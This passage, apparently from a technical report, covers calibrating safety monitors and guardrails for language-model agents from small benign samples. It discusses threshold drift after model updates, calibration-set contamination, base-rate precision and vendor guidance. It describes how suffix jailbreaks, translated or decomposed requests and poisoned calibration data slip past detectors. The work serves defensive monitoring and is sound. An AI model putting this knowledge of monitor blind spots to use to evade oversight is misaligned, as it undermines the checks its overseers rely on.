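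Their system, OWAD, tests whether a sample of the detector's outputs from the earlier period has the same distribution as a sample from the later one. The test needs no labels, but it can't determine whether the new outputs reflect a change in ordinary behavior or an attack. People have to inspect some of the new items to find out, so OWAD selects the few that account for most of the difference.

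Replacing the model that an activation probe reads also changes the probe's scores, even if customers keep writing the same things. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* by keeping the prompts fixed and replacing the model. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and used the same probe and threshold on the model's successor. They did this for 16 updates of public models, two of them on two data sets, for a total of 18 cases.

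The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. It rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. At the firm's volume, that would raise false alarms from 20 to 302 a day. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. For a probe on a middle layer, the share of safe prompts flagged only because they sound dangerous rose from 5% to 48%.

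Eight of the ten large increases were in the first group of nine cases, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In the second group, which mostly replaced one tuned version with a later one, two rates doubled and one fell to about a twentieth. Where the rate fell, the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%, so a firm that only counted alarms could have mistaken the change for an improvement. A firm whose vendor upgrades an agent is probably closer to the second group. However, the groups also differed in how the models received their prompts, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results between the groups to the type of update.

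Fine-tuning a model can have the same effect. Shire and Kim trained Mistral 7B for 25 steps on a safety data set and found that the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on general instructions, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. They interpret this to mean that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful, but each figure comes from a single training run.

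### Why AUROC missed the change

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. The threshold stays where it was, however, and more benign scores now exceed it. An update can also stretch the scores around their average, again without changing their order. Shire and Kim asked whether these two effects, a new mean and a new spread, are enough to explain the false-positive rates they observed. Their two-moment model transforms each benign score s from before the update into

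μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterward. The share of transformed scores above the old threshold is the rate the model predicts.

For example, suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set at 2.33 to flag 1% of benign prompts. After an update, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.8)/1.5 = 1.02 standard deviations above the mean, and the monitor flags 15% of benign prompts. The change in the mean alone would have raised the rate to 6%.

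Shire and Kim registered their predictions before scoring the second group of updates. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the two-moment model estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. A version that used only the mean did so in 73%. Many of those rates had barely changed, which made them easy to match. For the 22 that had changed substantially, the full model was within the same factor 17 times and the simpler version 9 times. The model uses scores from after the update, so it can explain a change but can't forecast one.

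A deployer can turn this into a check that needs no new labels, provided it kept the benign prompts that set the threshold T. It runs them through the updated model, computes the new mean and standard deviation, and compares two bell-curve tails:

G = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Z follows a standard bell curve. If G is at least 2 or at most 0.5, the false-positive rate has probably doubled or halved. In the first group of updates, the check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate really had changed that much and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the damaging changes. A standard test for any difference between the old and new score distributions flagged 97%, but it also raised an alarm for 46% of the harmless changes, because a distribution can change without affecting the part near the threshold.

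Counting how many stored prompts exceeded T before and after the update did about as well as the bell-curve version, but Shire and Kim had 1,000 stored prompts for this comparison. With 40 prompts and a 1% threshold, usually none would exceed T before the update, so the firm would have to use the bell-curve version and accept its assumption about the scores.

To fix this, the deployer scores the stored benign prompts with the updated model and sets a new threshold from those scores. In all nine cases in the first group, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The deployer needs to have kept the text of the prompts, not just their old scores. Sampling error remains, and with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the real false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points.

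Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. On one data set, the probe for Mistral caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. A firm that monitors whole conversations has another problem, because its stored conversations contain the old model's replies. Scoring these conversations with the new model accounts for the change in how the model processes text, but not for any change in how it answers customers.

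### Harmful items among the presumed benign

The calibration set can also mistakenly include some of the behavior the monitor should catch. Suppose one of the firm's 40 conversations is an attack that staff failed to recognize, and it gets the highest score. The threshold, set at the second-highest score, is then the highest of the 39 benign scores, and the average false-positive rate falls from 4.9% to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the two highest scores both belong to unrecognized attacks, the threshold is the lower of those two scores. The false-positive rate may then be close to zero, and the monitor catches only attacks that score higher than that.

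Even a low rate of mislabeled conversations can contaminate a small sample. If 1% of the conversations that staff would pass as benign are really harmful, a sample of 40 has a 33% chance of including at least one harmful conversation and a 6% chance of including two or more. At 3%, the chance of two or more is 34%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. If the calibration set contains n₀ benign and n₁ harmful items, then

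average false-positive rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of the harmful calibration items that score at or below the threshold. With one harmful item that scores above the threshold, F is 0 and the bound is 5% − 0.95/40, or 2.6%, close to the 2.5% from counting.

Contamination can raise the false-positive rate only if F is greater than 1 − α, meaning nearly all the harmful items score low. Even then, four harmful items among the 40, all with very low scores, would raise the bound to only about 5.5%. So mislabeled examples mostly make a monitor miss attacks, and the firm is unlikely to notice this from its false alarms.

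Large automatically labeled collections can contain many such items. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label their data piece by piece. Within traces that also contained harmful pieces, their probe flagged 21% of the pieces labeled benign. When they looked through these, many appeared to be harmful. People who read 40 conversations closely should do better, but they can still all miss the same problem, as in the earlier example of the delivery addresses. Anyone who can add examples to a calibration set could also exploit this effect, so the set needs the same protection as the monitor.

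Deleting the highest-scoring examples without reading them removes benign ones too, which makes the threshold too low. Suppose the firm discards the two highest-scoring of its 40 conversations, both of them benign, and sets the threshold at the second-highest score among the other 38. That score was originally the fourth highest, so the average false-positive rate is 4/41, or 9.8%, twice the target.

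Bashari and colleagues propose that people review the highest-scoring examples and remove only the harmful ones. They tested this on six image datasets at a 1% target, with 3% contamination in the calibration set. The table gives each method's detection relative to using the contaminated set unchanged.

| Treatment of the calibration set | Realized false-positive rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
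| Left as it was | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| All harmful items removed (impossible in practice) | 1.0% | 1.55 |
| 50 highest-scoring items checked, harmful ones removed | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| Highest-scoring 3% deleted unchecked | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| 50 random items checked, only the benign ones kept | 0% | 0 |

Checking the top 50 items recovered almost all the detection lost to contamination. Deleting items without checking them led to more detection, but only because it broke the false-positive limit. Using the same amount of reading to build a small clean set led to no detection, because guaranteeing an average false-positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples. At 5% contamination, checking the top 50 items recovered about four-fifths of the lost detection.

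Their proof covers cases where the number of items checked is at most α(n + 1), and the guarantee then loosens by only 1/(n₀ + 1). The firm could therefore enlarge its calibration set while reviewing few of the added conversations. It could score one day's 2,000 unreviewed conversations and have staff read the 100 with the highest scores. After removing any attacks, it would set the threshold near the 100th-highest remaining score. The threshold would depend on about 100 scores instead of two, so its relative spread would fall from about 70% to about 10%. Attacks hidden among the low-scoring conversations would hardly affect the threshold. The method assumes that a day's traffic is representative and that staff can recognize an attack.

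### A few local examples or many borrowed ones

The firm can now compare its 40 conversations with a much larger sample from elsewhere. A threshold from a very large borrowed sample has almost no sampling error, but it flags some fixed share r of the firm's benign traffic instead of the target α. A threshold from n local examples is right on average but varies, with a variance of about α(1 − α)/n. The two have the same typical error (in the root-mean-square sense) when

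n ≈ α(1 − α)/(r − α)².

| Target | Real rate of the borrowed threshold | Local examples needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 475 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 76 |
| 5% | 10% | 19 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2,475 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 396 |
| 1% | 2% | 99 |

When the borrowed threshold flags twice as much as intended, the formula reduces to 1/α − 1, which is also the smallest number of local examples that can support an average guarantee. A firm with that many local examples is therefore about as well off as one with unlimited examples from a source that doubles the intended flag rate.

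At a 5% target, the firm's 40 conversations give a typical error of 3.3 percentage points. MTK's thresholds from Dolly were off by 6.6 to 22.2 points on ToxicChat, so 40 local examples would have been clearly better. At a 1% target, the borrowed examples are slightly better. With 40 examples, the firm's best option is to set the threshold at the highest score, which gives an average rate of 2.4% and a typical error of 2.8 points. Karne's thresholds from 10,000 WildChat messages were off by 1.0 to 2.6 points on LMSYS. But customer-service conversations probably differ more from WildChat than LMSYS does, so thresholds from WildChat would probably be less accurate for the firm.

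The firm usually doesn't know r, but it can use its 40 conversations as a rough test of a borrowed threshold. If the real flag rate is 5%, the threshold has a 4.8% chance of flagging five or more of the 40, so five flags would be good evidence that the threshold is too low. This test would catch a threshold with a real rate of 27.2% about 99% of the time, but one with a rate of 11.6% only half the time, so passing it isn't very reassuring. Even if the threshold flags exactly two of the 40, as planned, the real rate could still be as high as 15%.

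The same trade-off applies to old and new examples from the firm's own traffic. Suppose the firm has 400 reviewed conversations from last spring and 40 from this week, and wants to flag 5% of benign traffic. The 40 recent conversations give a better threshold only if the threshold set from the old ones now flags more than about 8% of benign traffic or less than about 2%. If only the model has changed and the traffic has stayed the same, the firm can score all 400 old conversations again with the new model.

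## What a small baseline does to the detection of real threats

The firm's 40 conversations are all benign, so the firm can't use them to estimate how many attacks the monitor will miss, and reviewing more benign conversations wouldn't help. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) note in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without prior information about the kinds of abnormal input that might arrive.

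One of their examples shows why. Suppose a monitor adds two independent scores, one for unusual wording and one for unusual actions. Both follow a standard bell curve on benign traffic, and the threshold for their sum flags 5% of that traffic. If an attack raises both scores by one standard deviation, the monitor catches it 41% of the time. With the same benign data, an attack that raises the action score by one standard deviation and lowers the wording score by one leaves the sum unchanged, so the monitor catches it 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags benign traffic.

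### Eleven benign prompts

A stricter limit on false alarms reduces detection, sometimes sharply. Tehabsim and colleagues measured this for the MTK detector on Llama 2 after setting its threshold on messages from real chatbot users. When the detector flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, it caught 11.4% of the suffix jailbreaks. With a slightly lower threshold, it flagged 7.6% of benign prompts and caught all the suffix jailbreaks. They measured the false-positive rate on 500 benign prompts, so the two settings differ by only 11 false alarms.

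A small calibration set moves the false-positive rate by much more than that. Suppose the firm's monitor behaved like this one, with the threshold at the second-highest of 40 scores. By the Beta law, the real false-positive rate has a 64% chance of being below 5.4%, where the monitor catches at most 11% of these attacks, and an 18% chance of being above 7.6%, where it catches all of them. Two firms with identical monitors and customers could get opposite results, and neither could tell from its benign scores which result it had.

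The high-confidence guarantee makes it almost certain that the monitor will miss most of these attacks. If the firm sets the threshold at the highest of 59 scores, it has a 96% chance of a false-alarm rate below 5.4% and less than a 1% chance of one above 7.6%. A much larger calibration set wouldn't help. With 1,000 examples and a 5% target, the false-alarm rate would reliably be close to 5%, so the monitor would still miss most of these attacks. The firm would do better to accept 152 false alarms a day instead of 100, but it could learn this only from examples of the attack.

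### Good rankings with few catches

The AUROC for suffix jailbreaks on Llama 2 was 0.942. If benign and harmful scores followed bell curves of equal width, that would mean detecting about 72% of these jailbreaks at a 5% false-positive rate. Actual detection was far lower because this family's scores bunched just below the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same combination of high AUROC and low detection in other families.

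| Language model | Attack family | AUROC | Caught at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Requests translated into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | Jailbreak templates evolved by a search program | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | Requests broken into innocent-looking parts | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Vicuna | Requests translated into Zulu | 0.866 | 10.8% |
| Vicuna | Suffix jailbreaks | 0.850 | 2.6% |

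Other detectors have the same problem as MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a language model and a detector that uses the model's internals. In 11 of them, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizable family of threats despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more. This was still true of nine combinations when the researchers left out the suffix jailbreaks.

They also attached the suffixes to 850 different harmful requests. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.7% of these requests with a suffix and 96.9% without one. The suffixes are gibberish to a human reader, but they made the requests look more normal to MTK. The perplexity detector, which uses only the text, caught every suffix jailbreak on three of the four models, even at a 1% target. On those three models, its average detection rate across all twelve families was only 21% to 25% at a 5% target.

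Lowering the target false alarm rate from 5% to 1% cut MTK's average detection rate from 57% to 13% on Llama 2, from 74% to 17% on Llama 3, from 61% to 16% on Mistral and from 55% to 37% on Vicuna. None of the detectors that use the model's internals averaged more than 42% detection at the 1% target. At the firm's volume, the change would prevent 80 false alarms a day.

### How many alarms are real

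Suppose that two of the firm's 2,000 daily conversations are harmful and that the monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations. The false-positive rate averages 2.4% when the threshold is set at the highest of 40 benign scores. The monitor then raises an average of 1.6 true alarms and about 49 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 31 is real. If the monitor caught every harmful conversation, about one alarm in 25 would be real.

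The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When harmful items are rare, the many benign ones dominate the denominator. People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits a paper from 2000 in which Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate for this reason. Erbacher complains that the field still has no clear understanding of how low that is.

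For half of the firm's alarms to be real at 80% detection, the formula requires a false-positive rate of 0.08%. The firm would need about 1,250 calibration examples to guarantee that rate on average, and about 3,740 to guarantee it with 95% confidence. Detection would probably fall at such a strict threshold, in which case the firm would need even more examples.

Published tests can hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behavior in records of an agent's actions. In test sets that included both normal and abnormal behavior, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or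 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If half the sessions were attacks and its two error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 80%. At the firm's attack rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 250 false alarms for every true one.

Precision also depends on the kind of benign traffic. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of benign sessions that were hard to distinguish from attacks.

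Some services have more harmful traffic than the firm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict bad behavior before it happens, puts malicious requests at roughly 8% of real-world queries to language models. By its standard, a monitor is informative if it misses no more than 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. With 8% harmful traffic, a monitor that misses exactly 25% can meet that standard with a false-positive rate of 2.8%, which 40 benign calibration examples can support on average. When threats are rarer, the monitor needs more benign examples to meet the same standard. With 0.1% harmful traffic, it needs a false-positive rate of 0.03%, which takes about 3,100 examples.

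### The floor on evidence

A firm might hope that a real attack would score so high that staff could pick it out from the 49 false alarms. Raw scores may help with this, but 40 examples can't say how strong the evidence is. The usual measure is a conformal p-value, which estimates how often a benign item would score at least as high:

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

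If a conversation scores higher than all 40 calibration examples, its p-value is 1/41, or about 2.4%, no matter how far its score exceeds the highest of them. With n calibration examples, no conversation can have a p-value below 1/(n + 1).

This floor causes trouble for a firm that wants to limit the share of its alarms that are false. Statisticians call the expected value of that share the false discovery rate, counting it as zero when there are no alarms. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which takes a batch of m items and a target α for the false discovery rate:

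1. Sort the m p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k items with the lowest p-values, or nothing if no k qualifies.

Suppose a firm has 99 calibration examples, tests 1,000 items and wants at most 10% of its flags to be false on average. To flag k items, the procedure needs k items with p-values of at most 0.1 × k/1,000. The lowest possible p-value is 1%, so k must be at least 100, and the procedure flags at least 100 items or none. It can reach this threshold if 100 items outscore every calibration example, or if a larger number score slightly lower, such as 200 items with p-values of 2% or less.

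If the batch contains 50 attacks and the detector is perfect, all 50 reach the floor, along with about ten benign items. That total of about 60 is almost always too few for the procedure to flag anything. The procedure still meets its target for false alarms because it raises no alarms at all.

With 40 calibration examples and 2,000 conversations, the firm would need at least 488 flags in a day. For two perfectly detected attacks to be enough on their own, it would need 9,999 calibration examples. In general the requirement is

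n ≥ 1/(απ) − 1,

so testing a week's traffic at once doesn't help if the harmful share π stays the same. Allowing half the flags to be false lowers the requirement to 1,999.

*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) examines the combined effect of this floor and an imperfect detector. In its simulations with 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 tested items and a 10% target, a perfect detector found all the anomalies when there were ten, but only 3% on average when there were five. When there were ten, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 found 10% of them on average and found none in 87% of batches.

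Three detectors were also tested on each of eight real data sets, using batches of 100 items with five anomalies. With 100 calibration examples, no detector found more than 4.3% of the anomalies on average. With 2,000, the share found depended mostly on the detector. It correlated strongly with how many anomalies scored above 99.5% of benign items (rank correlation 0.92) and much less with AUROC (0.43). Doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 examples typically changed the share by only 0.2 percentage points, so at that size a better scoring rule helped more than extra examples.

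Bates and colleagues point out that the procedure's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. For the median detector in these tests, 37% of calibration sets of 2,000 examples gave a false discovery rate above the 10% target. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that a high-confidence version of the procedure reduced that share to at most 5% for every detector, but the median detection rate fell from 10.3% to 0.7%.

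A different procedure might do better, but there is a limit. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, compare methods that use only a benign sample with an ideal method that uses the exact distribution of benign scores. They prove that if the sample is much smaller than the number of items tested, no method that uses only the sample can in general control the false discovery rate and still detect nearly as much as the ideal. The exception is a batch with many easily detected anomalies. If these make up half the items, five or ten benign examples can be enough, however large the batch. This might apply to a firm during a mass attack, but not to one with two harmful conversations a day.

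The firm can instead keep its fixed threshold and have staff read about 50 flagged conversations a day to find one or two attacks. At three minutes each, that is two and a half hours of work. This may be worthwhile if a missed attack would do serious damage, but the flags would be a poor basis for cutting customers off automatically, because most of them are false alarms.

### Testing on known attacks

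To measure misses directly, the firm fixes the threshold, runs the monitor on conversations known to be harmful and counts how many it fails to flag. As with false alarms, showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5% takes at least 59 independent examples, and the monitor has to catch them all. If the limit is 20%, 14 examples are enough, again with no misses. If the true detection rate is about 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 250 examples.

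Smaller test sets establish very little about a detector's accuracy. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports on a detector that sorts text into safe, suspicious and malicious. The detector correctly labeled 99.4% of 311 malicious records, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.7% to 99.8%. It correctly labeled one of only six suspicious records, with an interval of 3.0% to 56.4%.

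The firm would have trouble collecting harmful examples from its own traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the firm would have to read about 59,000 randomly chosen conversations, as many as its agent handles in a month, to find 59 harmful ones. It can't use attacks the monitor has already flagged to measure how many attacks the monitor misses, because the monitor caught all of those.

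A firm could write or borrow attacks to test its monitor, but the result depends on which ones it chooses. Karne took 647 harmful requests and worded each in blunt, direct and indirect ways with the same aim. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary messages, the classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. The model it was protecting answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect, and the classifier caught only 4% of those 340. A firm that tested on blunt requests would conclude that its monitor worked well, even though the model would have refused nearly all of them without it.

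All seven monitors in Karne's main comparison caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. For the indirect versions, the share caught was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large for refused requests as for answered ones. A measured detection rate therefore applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

### Estimating misses from unlabeled traffic

Developers can also estimate misses without identifying a single attack. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) consider scientists who use a classifier to identify insects in freshwater samples. Some insects will belong to species that weren't in the training data, and the scientists want an alarm for 95% of those insects. They have a clean set with only known species and an unlabeled set that also includes new ones. They don't know which insects in the unlabeled set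 belong to new species, but they know roughly what share do, or at least an upper limit on that share.

For a monitor, this means comparing reviewed benign conversations with ordinary unreviewed traffic. The flagged share of all traffic is a weighted average of the flagged shares of benign and harmful traffic, so

share of harmful items flagged = (share of all traffic flagged − (1 − π) × share of benign flagged) / π.

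Suppose 2% of traffic is harmful, and a threshold flags 5% of the clean set and 6.5% of all traffic. Benign items account for 0.98 × 5% = 4.9 percentage points of that 6.5%, which leaves 1.6 points for harmful ones. Since 1.6 is 80% of 2, the monitor catches 80% of harmful items. Liu and colleagues repeat this calculation at every possible threshold and choose the highest one that reaches the desired detection rate.

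The estimate is weak because it divides by π, the harmful share of traffic, which magnifies small errors. At the firm's π of 0.1%, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the share of all traffic flagged changes the estimated detection rate by 10 percentage points. With 40 examples, the firm's estimate of the share of benign traffic flagged is uncertain by about 2.4 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues prove that their method comes within ε of the desired detection rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each of the two sets contains more than

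½ × ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

items. With ε and δ both at 5%, this is about 315,000 items when 10% of traffic is harmful and 3.5 billion when 0.1% is. The firm would need about 4,800 years to handle that many conversations.

Their experiments showed that the bound is fairly loose, but the firm would still need a far larger sample than it has. Even estimating the detection rate at one fixed threshold to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 19 million conversations in each set, or about 4,400 if 10% of traffic were harmful. Liu and colleagues suggest enriching the unlabeled set with more of the unusual items where possible. If the firm did this, the benign conversations in the enriched set would still have to resemble those in the clean set, or the subtraction would give the wrong answer.

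The firm also has to know what share of the items is harmful. If it overestimates that share, the detection guarantee still holds as long as harmful items tend to score higher than benign ones, but the threshold is lower than necessary. In experiments on six data sets, overestimating the share by up to one percentage point raised detection by 1 to 5 points and the false-positive rate by 1 to 34 points. Liu and colleagues had no method guaranteed to find a valid upper limit on the share from the data.

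The method also assumes that future harmful items will come from the same distribution as those in the unlabeled set. This is reasonable for insects, but Liu and colleagues say it is not appropriate when there is an adversary. An attacker who learns which conversations get through can send more of them, so last month's detection rate no longer applies.

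## How a deployer can calibrate a monitor on a few of its own examples

Most firms buy a scoring rule instead of building one, so they usually turn first to the supplier for advice on how many examples they need. Some suppliers publish recommended numbers that agree well with the formulas in earlier sections. The largest suppliers mostly leave the question to the customer.

### What suppliers recommend

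0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic* is a vendor's guide to a guardrail that gives each prompt a suspicion score between 0 and 1. 0DIN asks customers to label at least 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts from their own traffic. It recommends 300 of each for more reliable numbers, and 1,000 of each to tell a 2% false-positive rate from a 5% one.

The advice on benign examples is consistent with the exact minimums. With 100 benign examples, a customer can promise a false-positive rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence and still use the second-highest score as the threshold. With 300, it can promise at most 1%. The 95% intervals around measured rates of 2% and 5% overlap with 300 examples but not with 1,000, where they run from 1.2% to 3.1% and from 3.7% to 6.5%.

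Attack examples are much harder to collect than normal ones, because a firm with two harmful conversations a day would have to read 50 days of traffic to find 100.

0DIN also supplies code that estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the rate on many random resamples of the same data. This fails when the threshold flags none of the benign prompts, because every resample then has no flags either and the code returns a range from 0% to 0%. With no flags among 100 benign prompts, the exact 95% upper limit on the rate is 3.0%.

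0DIN, the vendor, claims that the guardrail catches 88% of attacks and flags 9% of benign prompts at its default threshold. If those rates held for the firm's conversations, it would get about 180 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 100 would be real. 0DIN warns customers not to block prompts automatically at this setting without allowing for the false alarms.

API7 sells a gateway that sits between applications and language models. One of its guardrails blocks text that resembles any of a list of forbidden examples. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes how the company chose thresholds for five embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that it can be compared. For each model, API7 chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of 40 benign test prompts. With only 40 prompts, the true false-positive rates could be well above 5%. API7 tells customers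 not to copy its thresholds. A threshold of 0.55 flagged none of the benign prompts with one embedding model and 55% of them with another.

The big cloud providers let customers adjust how sensitive a monitor is, but don't say how many examples to calibrate it on. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns scores between 0 and 1 and lets the customer choose the threshold. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes three sensitivity levels and recommends testing them on a representative set of good and bad examples. One Microsoft service needs at least 50 examples, with no duplicates, to learn a new category of content, but these are examples of the content to catch, and they train the classifier instead of setting its threshold.

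OpenAI suggests its gpt-oss-safeguard model for developers with too few samples to train a classifier. The model takes a written policy and classifies content by whether it violates that policy. Developers would still need benign conversations to measure how often the model raises false alarms.

Models that reason before giving a verdict can also be hard to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one whose scores were 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which left almost no room to move a threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model's detection rate fell to about a tenth of its usual level.

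### Calibrating the whole curve

When a vendor retrains its detector, the scores change meaning. In Cisco's example, a customer's setting flags 1 benign request in 1,000, and an update shouldn't raise that to 1 in 200. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes Cisco's solution, which converts raw scores to a fixed scale. On this scale, 0.30 always means a 1% false-positive rate, 0.50 means 0.1% and 0.70 means 0.01%. The conversion needs only benign examples.

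1. Score n benign items with the new detector and sort the scores.
2. Label the k-th highest score with the false-positive rate that a threshold there would typically have, (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365). The highest score gets a separate label, 1 − 0.5^(1/n).
3. Join the labeled points with straight lines, so that any rate between them corresponds to a raw score.
4. Read off the raw score for each of about 10,000 rates, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and pair it with the fixed score for that rate.
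5. Fit a second curve through these pairs and ship it with the detector. It converts each new raw score to the fixed scale.

Berlin tested this on a public collection of 284,807 credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The calibration used 59,706 legitimate transactions, and the test used another 139,315. For targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the share of test transactions flagged was within 2.3% of the target in relative terms. At 0.01% it was off by 7.2%, but that figure is based on 13 flagged transactions, and the exact 95% interval for the share flagged runs from 0.005% to 0.016%.

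This is a good result from one detector and one random split, which also means that the calibration and test data came from the same source. (The paper's list of limitations mentions 24 legitimate transactions tied at the highest score. That would rule out any rate between 0 and 0.04%, so it conflicts with the reported result at 0.01%.)

For planning, Cisco recommends 16/p benign examples, where p is the target rate. This is the earlier formula for estimating a rate to within half its value. At a 5% target it gives 320 examples, while guaranteeing only that the rate is no higher than 5% takes 59. Both numbers are valid, but Cisco's is the better choice for a customer who wants a stable alarm volume.

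The method isn't designed for 40 examples. The labels in step 2 are close to medians, so about half of all calibration sets give a flag rate above the target. With 40 examples, the highest score is labeled 1.7%, and for rates below that the software extends a straight line through the two highest scores. If those scores were 0.70 and 0.80, it would put the 1-in-1,000 threshold at 0.866 and the 1-in-10,000 threshold at 0.870. If scores followed an exponential distribution, the 1-in-1,000 setting would flag 1.8% of conversations on average, or 37 a day instead of two. Berlin advises collecting more benign data for such targets instead of relying on the extrapolation.

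### Getting more from the same 40

The simplest option is to accept a higher limit on the false-alarm rate. At 95% confidence, the firm can promise a rate of at most 7.2% if it sets the threshold at its highest score, or 11.3% at its second-highest. The lower threshold catches more attacks but could raise up to 226 false alarms a day. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends a conversation to a review queue, but not if it cuts the customer off. 0DIN suggests using two thresholds, a high one for blocking and a lower one for review. With 40 examples, the firm has no evidence for where to set the high one, so it should start with review alone.

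A firm that fits its own detector also has to divide its 40 conversations between fitting the detector and setting the threshold. If it uses 20 for each, a new conversation that outscores all 20 calibration examples gets a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) describes ways to use the same conversations for both. In the leave-one-out version, the firm fits 40 detectors, each on 39 conversations, and uses each detector to score the conversation it left out. This gives the firm 40 calibration scores instead of 20, so the lowest possible p-value falls to 1/41. The cross-conformal version leaves out a group of conversations at a time, so the firm fits fewer detectors.

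The firm can then fit a final detector on all 40 conversations and compare its scores with the 40 stored ones. This assumes that adding or removing one conversation barely changes the detector. Suppose the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance with 38 features that follow bell curves. Fitting it takes at least 39 examples, which is exactly how many each leave-one-out detector has, so those detectors are far less stable than the final one and produce much larger distances. A threshold meant to flag 5% of normal conversations would flag about 0.2% on average, and the monitor would miss attacks it should have caught.

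A more careful version keeps all 40 detectors. It scores the new conversation with each one and counts how many detectors score their left-out conversation at least as high. This removes the mismatch but requires running 40 detectors on every new conversation. The scores still come from overlapping data, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. Hennhöfer and Preisach call the resulting p-values heuristic approximations and support them with stability arguments and experiments.

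Zwart uses leave-one-out estimates only for planning. In simulations with 500 examples, these estimates agreed closely with results from an independent sample, but Zwart bases formal claims only on a separate audit set that was not used to choose the threshold.

A firm with a ready-made detector can skip all of this, because the detector wasn't fitted on any of the firm's 40 conversations. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package that can calibrate a detector that someone else has fitted.

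### Borrowing from other customers

A vendor with many customers knows something about the firm before seeing any of its traffic. Suppose the vendor's standard threshold flags 5% of benign conversations for its average customer, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between customers. The firm tries this threshold on its 40 conversations and it flags six, or 15%. The firm could take the 15% at face value or put it down to bad luck, but a weighted average of the two rates is usually closer to the truth than either. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

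combined rate = (f + mK)/(n + K), where K = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

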